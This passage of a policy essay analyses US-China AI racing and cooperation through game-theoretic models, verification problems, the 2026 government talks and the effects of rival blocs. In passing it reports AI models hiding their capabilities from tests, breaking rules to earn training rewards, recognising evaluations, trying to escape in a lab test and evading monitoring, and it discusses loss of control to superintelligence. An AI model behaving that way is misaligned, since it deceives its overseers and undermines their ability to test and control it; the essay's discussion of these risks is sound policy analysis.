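The most common objection is that neither country trusts the other. Sheehan replies that modest forms of cooperation do not require trust. American officials should not simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but a detailed conversation would show whether the Chinese side had thought about the risk and knew how to test for it. This would give American officials some evidence of what China is able to do, though no guarantee that China will do it. Without such contact, leaders in each country are likely to assume that the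 other is ignoring safety altogether, and to race harder.

A pact on limits can work without trust if each country expects to catch the other cheating soon enough to respond. The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used for the prisoner's dilemma illustrate this. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a race is worth 2 to each, and racing while the other holds back is worth 4. If the rival has probability *p* of noticing cheating in time and joining the race, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p* on average. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when *p* is greater than one half.

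The required probability depends heavily on the value of being the only country with superintelligence. If that were worth 20 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 20 − 18*p*, and *p* would have to exceed about 94%. This fits Aschenbrenner's worry that a treaty would be unstable when a few months of secret work could bring dominance. If a secret project would probably end in loss of control, cheating is worth less and the required probability falls. So whether a pact would hold depends on the same beliefs about AI that divide the researchers.

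The next objection is that nobody can yet verify compliance well enough. The top of Epoch AI's estimated range for the Horinger data center, for example, was about four times the bottom. Satellite images also do not show whether the chips are training a new model or running a chatbot. To find out, inspectors would need to count the chips on site, examine records of what the chips had computed, and perhaps rerun part of a training job to check that the records were genuine. Governments and companies would fear that inspectors were there to steal secrets. Better algorithms could also let a country build a dangerous model with fewer chips than the limit allowed.

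Compliance with red lines on capabilities is also hard to verify. A test can prove that a model is able to do something forbidden, but a failed attempt does not prove that it is unable, since a different prompt might succeed or the model might be hiding what it can do.

Supporters of cooperation accept much of this objection, which is why the Venice statement calls for research on verification. They can also point out that it applies to every strategy. Under MAIM, too, a country has to know what its rival is building, and it would learn more with inspectors than with spies alone. An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods requires almost no verification. The objection is therefore a good reason to hold off on signing a treaty on superintelligence, but not to refuse talks.

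Beijing suspects that safety talks are another way to contain China. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and that they expected tighter American controls to follow. That expectation had some basis, as the new rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

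China has its own reasons to discuss AI safety. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing worries about American companies developing powerful hacking tools that China cannot use but that could be used against its telecom networks and logistics. Rules on misuse and crisis communication would help with that, whatever happened to chip exports. Sheehan wants to keep safety talks separate from chip exports. He argues that a country will not do good safety work as a half-hearted concession, and that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips.

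Policymakers in Washington fear giving up the American lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails for this reason, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The fear is reasonable for verified limits, which would constrain the leading country more than the one behind. It is a much weaker objection to an incident channel, which would not affect that lead. Sheehan adds that the United States may not always be ahead in safety testing and could one day benefit from Chinese discoveries.

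### The government talks of 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI, which led to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. American and Chinese accounts of the subject also differ. Brookings says the talks focused on military uses of AI, while Fudan University says they covered AI risks and global governance.

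Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but the two governments' official accounts differ. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths and does not mention AI. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump had told reporters that AI guardrails were on the agenda, according to The Next Web. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the governments signed nothing on AI.

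Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, Quartz reported. The meetings began in September. China's Commerce Ministry said the first dialogue was part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That was a practical way to start, but discussing AI safety alongside tariffs makes the bargaining that Sheehan warned against more likely.

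Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the clearest written commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. According to both, the countries will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November, and will set up a channel for incidents.

The White House and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" means AI here, as it does in the Commerce Department's announcement about chips.

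The announcement left out details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A stolen model, a cyberattack by an AI agent and a laboratory test in which a model tried to escape might all count, or only one of them might. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

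Bessent was more specific about November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have been close to what Sheehan proposed. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and noted that there was no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It remains unclear whether officials held a separate round that month.

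Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the regional summit the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump could reject global rules and accept a few shared with China without contradicting himself, but it is hard to tell what the "minimum guardrails" would require.

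The most concrete result came out a day later, when Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how it will work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone switched the system on.

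These talks support the modest version of the case for cooperation. Two governments that distrust each other and were fighting over chips still agreed in writing to talk and to warn each other. They have not agreed in writing to any limit on AI development, so the talks are little evidence of whether a stronger pact could hold. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the next meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Agreeing there on what counts as an incident would not reduce any lead either country has.

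## Does division into rival blocs raise the risk of catastrophe?

The United States and China are building separate chip supplies and AI institutions even as their governments talk. This division might lead to catastrophe by encouraging a race, but the size of that risk depends on how dangerous a race would be and whether China is racing. The division also has effects apart from encouraging a race, some of which could make a catastrophe less likely.

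### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then change the payoffs in three steps to reflect their objections to racing.

| Version | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each |
| Add the risks of a race | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each |
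| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |
| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |

The first change lowers the value of a race because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A race leaves less time for technical safety work and for slower tasks, such as passing laws or negotiating an agreement that would give the loser less reason to start a war. Much safety research consists of tests that warn developers when a system is too dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer that cannot stop without losing the race. If a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaced it. Racing is still the better choice at this stage, because its payoffs remain higher (4 against 3, and 1 against 0).

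The second change reflects doubts that racing would bring a decisive strategic advantage. A country might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and they could steal its models or sabotage its data centers before it got there. In this version, racing while the rival holds back is therefore worth no more than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still never worse than restraint, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race.

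The last change matters most because raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 produces a *stag hunt*, also called a trust dilemma. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Each country now does better by holding back if its rival does, and by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the higher payoff by arguing that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Someone who favors racing could reply that this assumes cooperation will work, which is what the two sides disagree about.

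They intend the numbers only as rankings, which are enough to identify the game but not to work out how much trust it requires. Suppose, as an illustration that is not in their paper, that the payoff for mutual restraint in the first row is 5 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. If *q* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 5(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, so holding back is better only when *q* is below one third. With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is better only when *q* is below two thirds.

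*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also describes a stag hunt. Its example gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, restraint would be the better choice unless the chance that the rival races is above about 89%. All three sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order but give different limits, so Washington cannot use the models to work out how sure it needs to be about Beijing.

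Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. Holding back alone might still be better if a mutual race were likely to end in human extinction.

### Three dangers of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country that races risks losing the race, provoking a war or losing control of AI. Two of them also wrote the payoff paper, so the two papers' agreement is not independent support.

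The simplest danger of a race is losing it, since at most one country can win. The United States is less likely to lose at present because it has more computing power, but that could change if China stole American models or found much more efficient methods.

War could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win a war. Even if Fearon is right that a first strike would fail, fear of one could make governments quicker to attack.

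But Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a country would attack just to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build advanced AI carries the danger of losing control of the technology itself. Competition would leave less time and money for safety research, and secrecy would make public scrutiny harder. If several countries could build superintelligence, the least cautious one might decide the outcome for everyone. Current AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, and can often tell when they are being tested. This is some direct evidence that AI is hard to control, but the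 claim that a superintelligence would take control is an extrapolation from it.

Katzke and Futerman's list replaces the danger of losing the race with a danger of winning it, which is that the few people in control of superintelligence could dominate their own country. They accept the premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know this, but argue that these premises make racing dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, as Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn. Superintelligence would also have to improve extremely fast to be decisive, because otherwise other countries could keep up. But fast improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it.

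This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It is a weaker reply to someone who expects gradual progress, but that person also has less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a rational government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race despite the risk to humanity. If it were confident that China would hold back, it would have no reason to accept the 10% risk.

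The conclusion that both governments would prefer restraint depends on leaders caring about the same dangers as their citizens. A president or general who expected to control the AI system might see concentrated power as a benefit.

### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when self-interest would lead two countries to stop developing superintelligence. A country that races is more likely to finish first, but if it does, it runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. A country that pauses takes full precautions and may still finish first. The best choice depends on how large the leader's advantage is, how much better winning is than losing safely, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

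A safe win has a value of 1, and the cost of a catastrophe is measured against that. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give three results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both countries race.
- If it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- If it costs more than about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

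If losing safely still brought 30% of the benefits of winning, the first threshold would fall to about 0.8. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a moratorium easier to reach.

A large lead can encourage the country behind to race even when the leader would pause. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both countries race or both pause, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 2, the leader would pause whatever its rival did. But the country behind would race, because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to work on safety, since China might treat an American pause as its best chance to catch up.

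*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that rivals will race however large the shared catastrophe might be. The fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and a country that holds back will still suffer if its rival causes the disaster. One difference between the two models is that in the one by Roussel and colleagues, one country's caution makes everyone safer, because a cautious country can still win and its system will then be safe.

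Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. In it, the countries choose only once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds. The 15% risk comes from surveys of experts, who may be wrong.

They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, the Bletchley summit, new safety institutes and opinion polls. But the polls are of Americans, and a moratorium would be stable only if China's leaders were worried too. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

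### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China was not racing to AGI. They saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project, and wrote that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that the country's leaders had not made it a national target. The government's AI+ Initiative instead promoted the use of AI throughout the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

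Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They do not see in AI development the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and note that even the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still moved between the two countries and that many leading models were open-weight, neither of which they would expect in a real race.

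Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. This is a reason to be suspicious of the idea, though companies can also profit from promoting something true. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind the article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, so these sources are less independent than they look.

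Some evidence supports the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a company's plan rather than a national program, but private companies are also doing most of this work in the United States.

Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a contrasting NBC News report from October 2025, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Beijing was also paying more attention to AI's risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that a 2024 resolution drafted by Xi and other Politburo members proposed an "AI security oversight system". With government support, Chinese experts launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025.

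If Chinese leaders became more interested in superintelligence, they might hold back for fear of losing control of AI, or they might race because they conclude that they cannot let the United States build superintelligence first. If Rendall and colleagues are right that disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive attack less likely, greater awareness in Beijing could make both an agreement and a war more likely.

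The public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI and becoming more interested in superintelligence, but that reaching it first is not the main aim of its policy. A secret project is possible, though China's shortage of advanced chips would limit it. China could also change its policy, especially if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

### The effects of division itself

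Division into blocs has already had some effects. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Both decisions made it harder for researchers to work together on safety, though neither required anyone to build AI faster.

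Rival blocs also find it harder to agree on shared standards. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes AI governance as fragmented among overlapping institutions with competing aims, and contrasts it with the broad cooperation behind the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. If the blocs use different safety tests, a developer could release a model in one bloc that would fail the other's tests. These obstacles to cooperation have been observed, but nobody has yet linked them to a particular accident.

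Division might also hide incidents. If a Chinese laboratory found that its model had evaded monitoring, an American developer using a similar training method might not hear about it until its own model did the same. The planned incident channel could help if it covers laboratory failures. This prediction about hidden incidents is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders cannot observe undisclosed incidents.

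Despite these costs, division may slow a rival and protect a lead. Export controls have contributed to the large gap in computing power between the United States and China, which researchers have measured only roughly. An October 2025 article in Phenomenal World argues that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Both effects could be real, since Chinese companies may have learned to do more with each chip while still having far fewer.

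A lead in models is harder to protect than a lead in chips. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), finds that open models have consistently caught up with leading ones within a few months. If that continues, division might allow months of extra time for safety work, but probably not the two years Aschenbrenner wanted.

Division into blocs might also keep dangerous models away from other countries and criminals. But a bloc that wants allies has a reason to give its models away. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect China to keep supporting open models because these models win goodwill abroad and let Chinese developers benefit from other people's improvements. Once a company has released an open-weight model, restrictions on chips cannot undo the release.

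Division could also affect the risk of war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI increases the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A war there would hurt any country that depends on those chips, so China will have less to lose from one as it builds its own supply. This is an argument about incentives, and many other things would influence a decision to go to war.

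### Can knowing less be safer?

Separate blocs may know less about each other's progress, and there is a surprising argument that this would lower the risk of catastrophe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams racing to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability score, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score after subtracting its precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The teams act in their own interest and make no agreements.

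In the paper's model, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Consider­ing a rival's success as bad as a disaster, two teams might have capability scores between 0 and 2 and precautions between 0 and 1. The formulas then put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any scores, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. The risk is highest when both scores are known because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead.

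An exception can arise when the teams are less hostile and cutting precautions matters more for winning than capability does. It can then be safer for every team to know all the scores than to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust the teams would need for an agreement.

The result is a reason to be careful about publicizing how close a rival is. It applies less clearly to inspections, because inspectors can support an agreement between rivals, and the model does not allow agreements. It does not justify hiding accidents or safety methods, because the model includes only information about capability.

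The same model captures the main trade-off of bloc division. When both teams know the scores, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to the maximum, so the leader is more careful when its lead is larger and less careful when enmity is greater. If chip restrictions doubled both the American lead and the enmity between the two countries, the model would predict no gain in safety. No one has measured enmity in this sense, so the formula can't be used to determine which effect is larger in practice.

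Governments can try to keep a lead without cutting off all contact. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give the other its weapons designs. The United States could similarly keep its chip restrictions while sharing methods for controlling AI that pass Sheehan's test of adding much more safety than capability.
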